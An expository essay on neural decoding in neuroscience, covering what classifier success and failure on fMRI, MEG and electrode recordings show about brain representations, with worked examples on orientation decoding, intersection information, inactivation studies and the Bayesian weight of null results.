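# Failed decoding in neuroscience and what it shows about absent representations

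## What neural decoding measures

Neural decoding is the prediction of what a person or animal sees, remembers or chooses from recordings of brain activity. Researchers record the activity while subjects look at known pictures, hold known items in memory or make choices. They train a statistical model on part of the recordings and test its predictions on the rest. The method is also called multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) because the model uses the pattern of activity across many measurement points rather than the average level. Engineers have used such models in brain-computer interfaces since at least the 1980s, according to *MVPA-Light*, a paper on an MVPA software package. Cognitive neuroscientists adopted them widely only in the late 2000s.

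Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. For prediction, an engineer building a prosthetic limb wants the highest accuracy available and need not care where in the signal it comes from. For interpretation, even low accuracy can be enough. If a model gets 55% of two-way choices right, and this is statistically above chance, the recorded activity differs between the two conditions. Researchers disagree about what that difference, or the failure to find one, reveals about the brain.

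### One experiment, step by step

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), a philosophical critique of neural decoding, explains the method with a hypothetical experiment. A volunteer lies in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain, and looks at striped patches called gratings. The stripes have one orientation on some trials and another on the rest. The experimenter wants to know whether activity in the visual cortex differs between the two orientations.

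The scanner divides the brain into voxels, the smallest volumes of tissue that it measures separately, and each trial yields one number per voxel. The experimenter then picks a region, here the part of the primary visual cortex (V1) that processes the area around the centre of gaze. V1 is the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. If the region has N voxels, each trial becomes a list of N numbers, x₁ to x_N, or equivalently a point in N-dimensional space.

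Next comes the classifier, usually a linear one. It computes a weighted sum of the measurements,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

and compares the sum with a threshold. Above the threshold it assigns the trial to one orientation, below it to the other. In the N-dimensional space this amounts to a flat boundary with one orientation on each side. Training consists in adjusting the weights until the boundary sorts the training trials as well as it can.

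A classifier's success on the trials used to train it proves nothing. With a hundred voxels and forty trials, there are more weights than trials, and some set of weights will almost always sort the trials perfectly even if the measurements are pure noise. So the experimenter tests the classifier on data not used in training. Scanning sessions are divided into separate runs, which makes this easy to do by cross-validation. With eight runs, the experimenter trains the classifier on seven and tests it on the eighth, repeats this until every run has served once as the test, and averages the eight accuracies.

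If the two orientations appear equally often, guessing is correct 50% of the time. The experimenter uses a statistical test to determine whether the classifier's average accuracy is reliably above this chance level. If it is not, the decoding result is null. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that wrong assumptions about the noise lower a classifier's accuracy on fresh data and do not inflate it, so they make the procedure more likely to miss information that is present.

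What a positive decoding result shows depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a classifier that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would work on activity from almost any stage of vision, including the retina, because any two different photographs produce different responses there. Testing whether a region distinguishes cats from dogs in general requires training the classifier on some cats and dogs and testing it on others.

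### What the instruments pick up

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds, rather than the firing of neurons itself. Voxels in ordinary studies are two to four millimetres on a side. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel can hold about a million brain cells. The signal also does not closely follow what a region sends to other regions. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can’t Do with fMRI*, reviewed experiments that combined scanning with electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys. The blood response reflected the region's input and local processing more than its output of spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another. In some cases the blood response remained as strong as before even though spiking had stopped entirely.

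Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen consumption alongside the fMRI signal in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction from the one the signal suggested. "Activity" is therefore a loose word for what the scanner measures, though a classifier can still tell two conditions apart when the sign is flipped, because its weights can be negative or positive.

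Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the brain's electric currents from outside the head, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures the corresponding voltages on the scalp. Both track events at the scale of milliseconds, but they detect only the combined activity of large groups of neurons. A measurable MEG signal requires tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons to be active in synchrony, according to *The brain timewise*, a review of the role of timing in brain function, and currents that run in opposite directions largely cancel. In *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*, Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues (2024) discuss patients who had electrodes on the brain and on the scalp at the same time. The scalp recording showed 90% of the epileptic discharges that spanned more than 10 square centimetres of cortex, 10% of the smaller ones, and none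 under 6 square centimetres.

Those patients have drug-resistant epilepsy, and surgeons implant the electrodes to find where the seizures start. Researchers can run experiments during the hospital stay. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, put the reach of a standard intracranial contact at 3 to 5 millimetres of cortex and that of a microelectrode at 50 to 200 micrometres, with a signal ten to a hundred times cleaner than on the scalp. But clinical need determines where the electrodes go, so some areas get none, and coverage of the occipital and parietal lobes, at the back and top of the brain, is often thin.

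Fine electrodes can also isolate the spikes of single neurons, mostly in animals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* covers 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice, just under 900 neurons for each of its 699 probes. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* describes a macaque experiment that is more comparable to human imaging but recorded far fewer neurons, between 13 and 44 per animal. Its microwires were clustered within about one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly the size of a single voxel. They resolved only a few dozen of the cells whose activity a scanner would combine into one signal.

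### Population codes, and what averages hide

The case for looking at patterns rests on the idea of a population code, in which information lies in the joint response of many neurons, each of which responds to a range of inputs. For example, a neuron might fire most to vertical stripes and less as they tilt further in either direction. Its firing rate alone cannot distinguish a ten-degree tilt to the left from a ten-degree tilt to the right, but the two tilts can be distinguished by also using the firing rate of a second neuron that prefers leftward tilts.

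Averaging across voxels discards information carried by the pattern of their responses. Suppose a region has two voxels, and that left-tilted gratings produce responses of 3 and 1 while right-tilted gratings produce 1 and 3. Both means are 2, so a comparison of average activation shows no difference. A linear classifier with weights of +1 and −1 outputs +2 for left-tilted gratings and −2 for right-tilted ones, so a threshold of zero separates them without error.

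Decoding from several voxels together can also benefit from a voxel that carries no signal. If a neighbouring voxel carries a signal plus the same noise, subtracting the noise-only voxel from it leaves a cleaner signal. A test that examines one voxel at a time cannot make use of such voxels.

Brain imaging had found a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, that responds more to faces than to other things, and some researchers thought it was a specialised module for faces. In 2001 Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues tested the rival view that the pattern of responses across a wide stretch of cortex, including weak responses, distinguishes every category. Their experiment, reported in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, made pattern analysis popular. They scanned six people who looked at faces, cats, houses,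 chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures.

They trained no classifier. They split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered runs and correlated the patterns. If the response to chairs in the even runs resembled the response to chairs in the odd runs more than the response to shoes, they counted a correct identification. Chance was 50%, and the patterns gave the right answer in 96% of such pairwise comparisons. When a category had to beat all seven others at once, where chance is 12.5%, it did so 83% of the time. (*The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a later software paper, applies a trained classifier to the same data and leaves out one of the twelve runs at a time.)

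For each pair of categories, Haxby and colleagues then excluded every voxel whose strongest response was to either of the two, and accuracy fell only to 94%. When they also excluded the neighbouring voxels, it was still 92%. Most of the information that distinguished a face from a house was therefore also present in voxels that responded most strongly to other categories. An analysis limited to the places where the response peaked would have missed it.

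A 2001 fMRI study concluded that representations of faces and objects are widely distributed and overlapping. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model of object recognition on six categories of photographs and ran pattern analyses on its internal activations. The same model produced results consistent with both the 2001 study and a later fMRI study that contradicted it, which suggests that pattern results alone may not be enough to decide between the two studies' conclusions.

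The 2001 data also contain a few failures. Within the region that responded most to faces, Haxby and colleagues could identify every category better than chance except shoes. Shoes were identified correctly in 70% of comparisons, but accuracy varied so much among the six participants that it was not reliably above the chance level of 50%. In the region that responded most to cats, accuracy was reliably above chance for scissors (69%) but not for bottles (65%).

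### Present, readable, used

Whether the face-preferring region represents shoes depends first on what "represent" means. Ritchie and colleagues adopt a deliberately minimal definition, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that a pattern of activity represents something if it serves to convey information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Both definitions require information and a functional role. Decoding directly measures only the information, and three different claims lie between that and a functional role.

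The weakest is that information is present. This requires only that activity in the region depends statistically on the stimulus, and information theory supplies a measure, the mutual information between stimulus S and response R:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the stimulus before observing the response, and H(S|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally frequent gratings, H(S) is one bit, and the response carries information about the stimulus if H(S|R) is less than one bit.

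A stronger claim is that the information is readable, meaning that some limited procedure can extract it. The usual standard is a single linear step, because one neuron connected to enough of the population could carry it out by summing its inputs. Neuroscientists call information in such a format explicit. Information can be present without being explicit. For example, all the visual information a person uses to tell cats from dogs passes through the retina, but the retinal responses to the two animals are so entangled that no weighted sum of them can separate new cats from new dogs. Later stages of vision have to rearrange the information before a linear step can extract it.

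The brain uses information if later processing or behaviour depends on it, and a classifier's success does not establish this. Hebart and Baker describe a 2006 competition in Pittsburgh in which teams used fMRI data to predict how people had experienced segments of a film. Many of the voxels behind the winning predictions turned out to lie in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, and the most predictive ones may have reflected head movement and changes in bodily noise. The model could decode information from these voxels, but the ventricles contain no neurons to use it.

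Researchers draw two inferences about representation from decoding results. The inference from success is that if a classifier can predict the stimulus from a region's activity, there is strong evidence that the region represents it. Ritchie and colleagues named this principle the decoder's dictum, and they reject it. The inference from failure is that if accuracy is not reliably above chance, the region does not represent the stimulus. This inference relies on the premise that whatever the brain encodes and later reads must be decodable by some possible method. But an experiment tries only one or a few classifiers on one kind of recording, at chosen moments, with a limited number of trials.

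Neuroscientists rely on arguments from failure to find something, whether or not they use a classifier. Consciousness researchers do so when they compare people who report what they see with people who only watch. According to Stockart and colleagues, if brain activity differs between seen and unseen stimuli only when people have to report, researchers typically attribute the difference to processes that follow the experience, not to the experience itself. That conclusion holds only if the difference was absent from the brains of the people who only watched, and not just from the recordings.

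## Why successful decoding does not show what the brain uses

The decoder's dictum seldom appears in print as a stated principle. Ritchie and colleagues found it at work in experimental papers and reviews, several of them by people who developed decoding, and reconstructed the argument that would justify it:

1. If a classifier can distinguish the activity in two conditions, the activity carries information about the conditions.
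2. If activity represents something, some method can decode it. Otherwise it would not be a code.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals so closely that the brain can use whatever the classifier can extract.

If all four premises hold, a linear classifier's success is good evidence that the region represents what the classifier predicts.

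The first premise is hard to deny, and the second matters mainly for the inference from failure. Philosophers might object to the third, since many think representing something takes more than carrying information about it. Ritchie and colleagues are willing to grant the third premise, and argue against the fourth instead.

Defenders of the dictum insist on linear classifiers because a flexible nonlinear one could extract almost any feature from the signal, including features that no later stage of the brain could access. Kamitani and Tong, whose 2005 study of the visual cortex helped to start the field, warned that nonlinear methods might reflect the tuning of the algorithm rather than that of the neurons. A linear classifier can extract fewer features, and because a neuron can also sum its inputs, the classifier seems a reasonable model of a neuron at the next stage.

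A linear classifier combines measurements in a simple way, but during training it gives weight to any difference that helps to sort the trials, whatever the source. Ritchie and colleagues call such classifiers informationally greedy. They point out that linear decision formulas can work surprisingly well even with more or less arbitrary weights. With fMRI, the classifier is an even looser stand-in for the brain's own readout, because it adds up blood-oxygen signals, which no neuron receives as input. It can also be hard to find out which difference a classifier has used, and researchers argued about this for more than fifteen years even in the best understood part of the cortex.

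### Orientation in the primary visual cortex

Neurons in V1 prefer particular orientations, and those with the same preference sit together in columns that run through the thickness of the cortex. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022) reports that a human column is 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres wide. A voxel 3 millimetres wide therefore contains columns for every orientation, so we would expect it to respond about equally to all orientations.

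Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes how Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on brain responses to gratings tilted at 45° and 135°. They then showed participants both gratings overlaid and asked them to attend to one. The classifier identified the attended grating with nearly 80% accuracy.

One explanation attributed successful decoding to orientation columns. The columns are not perfectly regular, so by chance one voxel contains slightly more cortex that prefers 45° and its neighbour slightly more that prefers 135°. Each bias is tiny, but a classifier can combine many of them. This explanation excited researchers well beyond the study of vision because it implied that pattern analysis could detect neural structure finer than a voxel.

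Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, attributed decoding to a large-scale pattern in V1. V1 forms a map of the visual field, and they found that orientation preferences vary smoothly across it. Voxels for places above or below the centre of gaze tend to respond most to vertical stripes, and those for places to the left or right to horizontal ones. The preferred orientation points towards the centre, a pattern known as a radial bias. Ordinary voxels can capture a pattern this coarse, so a classifier can decode orientation from it without any signal from irregular columns. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, disagreed, concluding that decoding depends neither on a map spanning V1 nor on a stimulus with one orientation throughout. They used pairs of gratings with opposite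 tilts, so that a general preference for vertical or horizontal could not separate them.

Heeger and Merriam, who had both worked on the 2011 study, then questioned the source of its map. The stripes of a grating usually end at a circular edge on the screen. The change in contrast there adds other orientations to the image, and the resulting mixture depends on the angle at which the stripes meet the edge. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, call this effect vignetting. They ran gratings through a computer model of V1 and, at each location, summed the responses of the model's units over all preferred orientations. The summing should have removed any orientation preference, but the output still had a radial bias.

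The researchers tested the model's predictions in the scanner. They multiplied the gratings by a second pattern, either rings or wedges, which changed the edges but not the orientation of the stripes. The voxels' preferred orientations differed by 90 degrees between the two patterns, as predicted. A classifier did well when the researchers trained and tested it on gratings with the same added pattern. When they trained it on one pattern and tested it on the other, accuracy fell below chance, because vertical stripes with rings produced much the same activity as horizontal stripes with wedges. After they shifted the labels by 90 degrees, accuracy returned almost to its former level. The classifier had learned mostly how the stripes met the edges, even though its success with the same added pattern would normally be described as decoding orientation.

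It is less clear how much vignetting explains in other experiments. The model's predictions for single voxels correlated with the measured preferences at only 0.26 for one pattern and 0.20 for the other. A reviewer of a draft of *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* asked whether such correlations justified calling vignetting "a primary source" of the bias. The reviewer also cited earlier evidence of orientation information at every scale from single columns to about a centimetre.

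Roth, Kay and Merriam returned to the question with far more data. Eight people had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner. The researchers fitted two models to every voxel. The first pooled all orientations together, so it could capture the effects of edges but no real preference for an orientation. The second gave each orientation its own weight. On average, both explained about 3.1% of the variance in new responses. However, noise hurt the second model more because it had 57 parameters and the first had 8, and its relative performance improved in voxels with a cleaner signal. The equal averages therefore don't show that the voxels lack a real preference. When the researchers removed everything the first model could explain, a smooth and roughly radial map of orientation remained, so a coarse map exists alongside vignetting. Chance irregularities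 in the columns would have produced a scattered arrangement.

None of this cast doubt on whether V1 represents orientation, because recordings from single neurons in animals had shown decades earlier that it does. Applying the dictum to V1 therefore gives a true conclusion. But it would give the same conclusion if edges were the only information available to the classifier, and in a region where nobody has recorded with electrodes, there would be little evidence to correct the mistake.

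The same caution applies to *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, a 2026 study of two macaques. In one monkey, classifiers distinguished two gratings with 66.1% accuracy from V1 and 63.8% from TEO, an area much further along the pathway for recognising objects. The researchers interpret this as orientation coding returning at a late stage. They may well be right, but similar accuracies cannot establish that the two areas hold the same information about the gratings, or that later areas use the information decoded from either one.

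### Motion direction in V1 and V5/MT+

A defender of the dictum could concede that successful decoding is not enough to show that a region represents a feature, but still claim that the region with the *best* decoding is the one that represents it.

Motion is a difficult case for this proposal. V5/MT+ is specialised for motion, and most of its neurons respond selectively to direction. Fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. In *The Coding of Color, Motion, and Their Conjunction*, Seymour, Clifford and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers red or green dots rotating clockwise or anticlockwise around the centre of the display. Their classifiers reached 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+. By the proposed rule, V1 would be the better candidate for the brain's motion area. Seymour and colleagues did not conclude this, and suggested that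 the difference in accuracy might reflect how the two regions are organised.

The reversal is common. A 2025 study of motion in depth, *Single-Trial fMRI Decoding of 3D Motion with Stereoscopic and Perspective Cues*, lists several earlier examples and attributes them to coarse biases like those that complicate orientation decoding. *Brain representations of motion and position in the double-drift illusion* describes two such biases. V1, V2 and V3 respond more strongly to motion away from the edge of the stimulus, while V5/MT+ responds more strongly to motion towards the centre of gaze, wherever the edge is. A classifier applied to V1 can therefore use how the dots move relative to the border of the display.

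That explanation works for dots that drift in a straight line, but dots that rotate around the centre move alongside a circular border, not away from it, so the 86% in V1 may have another cause. V1 is also much larger than V5/MT+, which gives a classifier more voxels. Accuracy depends on such things as well as on how much the neurons respond to motion, so the percentages are a poor way to rank regions. If accuracy in V5/MT+ had been some ten points lower, a researcher might have reported a null result there, even though it is the brain's best-known motion area.

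### Labels, weights and causes

Even when a classifier picks up a signal from neurons, the experimenter chooses the labels. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who shows people pictures of living and non-living things and trains a classifier to tell them apart from brain scans. Later a colleague finds the pictures and the scans but no notes. She sees that the pictures divide into small things and large things, and trains a classifier on those labels instead. If the living things are all small and the non-living things all large, both classifiers sort the same activity into the same two groups, so their accuracy gives no reason to favour the label "living" over "small".

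The obvious remedy is another experiment, with elephants and thimbles. Gessell and colleagues agree that researchers should run it, but add that the new pictures may contain another overlap nobody has noticed. Their example from real research is Haxby and colleagues' experiment on the ventral temporal cortex. About ten years later, Konkle and Oliva found that activity on the underside of the same part of the brain also differs between objects that are smaller than a person in real life and objects that are larger. The apparent pattern for bottles could therefore have been partly a pattern for small things, though not entirely, since size does not separate a bottle from a shoe.

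A related problem is that a classifier's mistake does not show whether the brain made one. On most philosophical accounts, a state that can represent can also misrepresent, as when someone takes a distant cat for a dog. Suppose the living/non-living classifier labels a cow as non-living. It could give that output because the brain misrepresented the cow as non-living, because the brain correctly registered that the cow is large, or because the person saw the cow correctly and only the classifier made a mistake.

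Gessell and colleagues also describe applying a trained classifier to something new. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate the two and ignores those they share. If it separates them by friendliness, it will label a friendly-looking teddy bear a dog with high confidence. It will classify a rabbit at chance if the rabbit is equally friendly and aloof, even though the rabbit is alive, furry and a pet. A result at chance can therefore mean that the new item resembles neither category or both. In a memory experiment, the same result could come from a person who recalls neither of two items or from one who recalls both. Many researchers now add a neutral third category to the training, which helps to separate these cases, but they still do not know which features the classifier uses to define that category.

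Inspecting a classifier's weights can be an unreliable way to find out which voxels matter, because the most heavily weighted voxels can change between datasets that differ only by random variation. Anderson and Oates (2010) tested this with simulated data in *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis*. They created two types of pattern across 25 on-or-off voxels, added 5% noise and generated 20 datasets. A linear classifier averaged 80% accuracy, but every voxel was among the ten most heavily weighted in at least two datasets, and none was in more than 12. With larger patterns and a nonlinear classifier, accuracy was 100% every time, yet any two datasets shared on average only about 101 of their 500 most heavily weighted features.

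Weiskopf reports a similar tension in real scans. In one study, settings that made the weights more reproducible lowered accuracy from about 72% to 50%. In another comparison, the best classifiers designed to use few regions agreed on the five most important regions but used between 10 and 106 in total. A researcher who picks the most accurate classifier may therefore get a different map of the brain on another run.

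His larger complaint is that researchers confuse finding a reliable sign of a mental process with finding the activity that carries it out. In medicine, a haemoglobin A1C test indicates diabetes without measuring its cause. Similarly, if one brain area carries out a process and regularly drives another, a classifier can predict the process from activity in either area. For example, if two reasoning tasks require different button presses, a classifier can tell the tasks apart using activity in the motor cortex, but nobody would conclude that the reasoning takes place there.

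### What a success does establish

Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept most of these limits and still defend decoding, but they claim less for it than the dictum does. On their view, reliable success on new data shows that the recorded activity carries information in a format that the classifier can exploit. If the classifier is linear, the information is also explicit. That is a claim about what is available to the rest of the brain, and it can still be used to test theories. If a theory implies that a region discards colour, for example, reliable decoding of colour from that region's neurons counts against the theory.

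They also show how harder tests can make successful decoding more informative. To find out which features separate cats from dogs in a brain region, a researcher can train a classifier on photographs and test it on artificial images that contain only some of the features, such as the shape of the ears. To find out whether imagining something produces the same patterns as seeing it, the researcher can train on one and test on the other. Roth, Heeger and Merriam used the same logic when they trained on rings and tested on wedges. As Gessell and colleagues insist, such tests cannot rule out every hidden overlap, but each rules out a particular one. A claim that has passed several deserves more confidence than one based on a single accuracy figure.

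Kriegeskorte and Douglas are also cautious about impressive decoding results. When accuracy is well above chance but far from perfect, it is unclear whether the errors come from noisy measurements or from categories that overlap in the neural code. Reconstructions of what a person saw can also suggest that a brain region held more detail than it did. If the software can produce only natural-looking images, some of the detail comes from its built-in assumptions about how such images look.

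Their boldest claim is about decoders that predict behaviour instead of the stimulus. If a decoder can predict a person's judgements, perhaps including errors and reaction times, they think researchers can treat it as an abstract model of how the brain produces those judgements from activity in the decoded region. Weiskopf rejects this because training sets the decoder's weights to improve accuracy, not to reflect causal roles. A voxel that reflects a real cause of the behaviour can get a weight of zero because other voxels already provide enough information for the classification.

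### From the arrangement of activity to reaction times

Ritchie and colleagues also want to connect decoding with behaviour, but they do not think every such connection shows that the brain uses the decoded information. Activity in V1 can predict whether a person is experiencing a certain visual illusion, but V1 may only influence later areas, which may hold the information the person acts on. Information in a region may also correlate with behaviour even if the brain must rearrange it before using it.

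Psychologists have long described judgements with a space in which similar things lie close together, and have used distances in that space to predict how people categorise things and how quickly they respond. As a repair, Ritchie and colleagues propose looking for the same arrangement in the brain. If the distances between patterns of activity match a space that explains behaviour, then the format of the activity helps explain the behaviour, and not just the presence of information. Sha and colleagues did this with pictures of animals and objects. The activity whose arrangement matched people's similarity ratings fitted a gradual scale from less to more animate better than a sharp division between animals and objects.

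Reaction times allow a more specific prediction. Take a linear classifier with weights **w** and threshold θ. The distance of an activity pattern **x** from the boundary between its two categories is

d(**x**) = |**w**·**x** − θ| / ‖**w**‖,

where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight vector. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions from noisy evidence, treats an observer in much the same way, as someone who compares evidence with a criterion. Evidence close to the criterion makes for a hard decision and a slow response. If the brain reads the activity in roughly the way the classifier does, a larger d should go with a shorter reaction time. Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues found this relationship with both fMRI and MEG when people categorised objects.

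The test can also distinguish between regions that ordinary decoding does not. Weiskopf cites a 2018 study by Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, who could use activity in regions throughout the ventral visual pathway to decode whether a picture showed something animate. Activity in only some of those regions correlated with people's reaction times.

This test improves on the dictum, though Ritchie and colleagues do not claim that it is sufficient. A clear picture of a dog probably produces distinctive activity in many brain areas, and it also produces a fast response. An area could therefore pass the test because the picture was clear, without contributing to the response.

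### Errors and intersection information

Researchers can use mistakes to separate the stimulus from the response. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people as they discriminated between shapes, and compared correct trials with incorrect ones. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the category of the shape could be decoded from the early visual areas, which map the visual field, on both kinds of trial. In the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognising objects, it could be decoded only on correct trials. If people had relied on the pattern in the early areas, one would expect that pattern to be degraded on incorrect trials. So the information in the lateral occipital complex is the better candidate for what guided their answers.

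The conclusion depends partly on a failure to decode on incorrect trials, and decoding can fail for many reasons. Gessell and colleagues also point out that researchers seldom know why a participant erred. A tired participant may have processed the shape badly throughout the brain. Another may have recognised it perfectly but pressed the wrong button by accident, in which case a region the participant did use can look unused.

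Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, gave the general idea a name. Intersection information is the part of the information about a stimulus in a neural response that also informs the animal's choice. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, defined it for a stimulus S, a response R and a choice C as

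I_II(S;R;C) = min{ SI(S:{R;C}), SI(C:{S;R}) }.

SI stands for shared information. SI(S:{R;C}) is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice both carry, and SI(C:{S;R}) is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response both carry. Because the definition takes the smaller of the two, the result cannot exceed the information that any two of the three variables have in common.

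Two brain regions can allow equally accurate decoding of a stimulus but differ in how well they predict an animal's choice. Suppose an animal sees one of two equally frequent stimuli and chooses correctly on 75% of trials. A decoder applied to either region's activity also identifies the stimulus correctly on 75% of trials. The animal's choice always matches the stimulus decoded from region A, including when the decoder is wrong, while the decoding errors from region B are independent of the animal's errors.

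| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy, all trials | 75% | 75% |
| Decoding accuracy when the animal is right | 100% | 75% |
| Decoding accuracy when the animal is wrong | 0% | 75% |
| Information about the stimulus | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Intersection information | 0.19 bits | at most 0.05 bits |

An ordinary decoding study would find no difference between the regions. Region B has little intersection information because its response matches the animal's choice on only 62.5% of trials, which amounts to about 0.05 bits.

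Region A still might not cause the choice, because it might only receive a copy of the signal that does. If the copy had the same errors, region A's intersection information would be just as high. Panzeri and colleagues therefore wanted to combine the statistics with experiments that change the neural activity. Gessell and colleagues likewise expect that convincing evidence of representation will require intervention.

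### Switching a region off

When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise their firing as if they were adding up the evidence, and their activity predicts the monkey's choice. LIP therefore looked like a strong candidate for a region that makes decisions. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and the motion area MT in macaques performing this kind of task, then temporarily silenced each area with a drug.

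LIP activity correlated strongly with the monkeys' choices, and MT activity only weakly. Yet inactivating MT made the monkeys much worse at judging motion, while inactivating LIP did not measurably impair their decisions, even though the drug had silenced the same groups of neurons that had predicted the choices. The drug did work, since inactivating LIP changed the monkeys' behaviour in a separate task where they were free to choose between targets. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision signals in LIP are not critical for this kind of judgement and may reflect some secondary process.

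This result counts strongly against the decoder's dictum, because the monkeys did not need the area that was more strongly related to their choice.

But the argument now depends on a different kind of null result. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, with drugs and with a genetic method. The monkeys' decisions became biased, but the bias faded while the neurons were still inactive, quickly within a session and more slowly over successive sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues infer that other areas compensated.

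Katz and colleagues had considered this possibility. They found no sign of an effect that wore off over trials or sessions, and took that as evidence against several forms of compensation, so the disagreement is partly about the data and not only about how to interpret them. Still, if compensation can begin within a session, an average over the whole session can hide a deficit that was large at the start. An unimpaired animal may never have used the area, or it may have used the area until the experimenter switched it off and then managed without it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine the first trials after inactivation separately, and ideally also silence the areas most likely to take over.

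## How much a failed decoding attempt counts against a representation

Suppose a researcher records from a brain region while people look at two kinds of grating. Her classifier identifies the grating on 52% of the test trials, which her statistical test cannot distinguish from guessing. She could draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. This classifier failed on these data.
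2. The recorded signal lacks the information, so no classifier would have found it.
3. The firing of the region's neurons lacks the information.
4. The brain does not represent or use the information, in this region or any other, at this moment or later, in firing or in any other form.

Her experiment establishes only the first. To reach the second, she has to rule out chance, too few trials and an unsuitable classifier. For the third, she also has to show that the recording would have picked up the information if the neurons had carried it. For the fourth, she has to look for the information in other regions, at other times and stored in other ways.

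### The slogan and the formula

Scientists often answer a null result with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober assessed the slogan using the law of likelihood. According to this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if the first makes the observation more probable than the second does, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

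One of his examples is a fossil with features halfway between those of two living species. Finding such a fossil is evidence that the species share an ancestor. Suppose the chance of finding one is 1% if they do share an ancestor and 0.01% if they don't. Finding one then favours common ancestry by 100 to 1, while not finding one favours separate ancestry by 0.9999 to 0.99, or about 1.01 to 1. Not finding one is therefore evidence against common ancestry, but it is too weak to justify changing one's mind.

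The same reasoning applies to decoding. Let p be the probability of the representation before the experiment. Let s be the sensitivity, the probability of a positive result if the representation is there, and α the probability of a positive result if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the representation after a null result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − α)].

The null result changes the probability that the representation is present only through the ratio (1 − s)/(1 − α). If s is larger than α, this ratio is below one and the representation becomes less probable. So the slogan, taken literally, is false for any decoding test that succeeds more often when the representation is present than when it is absent. But if s is 0.10 and α is 0.05, the ratio is 0.95, and the null result makes almost no difference.

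Researchers can use the significance level, usually 0.05, as the value of α. The true α may be higher, because a classifier can succeed by using something else that differs between the conditions, such as the edges of a grating. The sensitivity, s, is much harder to know, and most disputes about null results are about its value.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer objects to what he calls the probabilistic view, on which absence of evidence counts when researchers had strong reason to expect a find. He points out that scientists who study the distant past seldom have such reason, yet routinely argue from absence. He suggests that they are entitled to do so because they can use the argument as a framework for investigating their auxiliary assumptions. The formula requires only that a find be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, which is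 a weaker condition than the one he attacks. Still, his proposal is good advice for a first null result in decoding, when nobody knows s. The researcher can then check the recording, the classifier and the timing, but she can't work out from his proposal how far to lower her confidence in the meantime.

### Trials and power

In this example, the representation is as likely to be present as absent, so p is 0.5, and α is 0.05. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the classifier's true accuracy is 55% if the representation is present. We assume for now that a representation always leaves a trace in the recording that makes this accuracy possible. The sensitivity then equals the test's statistical power, which is the probability that a real effect of the assumed size comes out significant.

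| Independent test trials | Correct answers needed for significance | Power | Probability of the representation after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 13% | 0.48 |
| 400 | 217 | 64% | 0.27 |
| about 1,100 | 578 | 95% | 0.05 |

With 40 trials, a classifier whose true accuracy is above chance fails the test 87% of the time. A null result lowers the probability of the representation only from 0.50 to 0.48, so the experiment was of little use as a test of absence. With about 1,100 trials, a null result would be strong evidence of absence.

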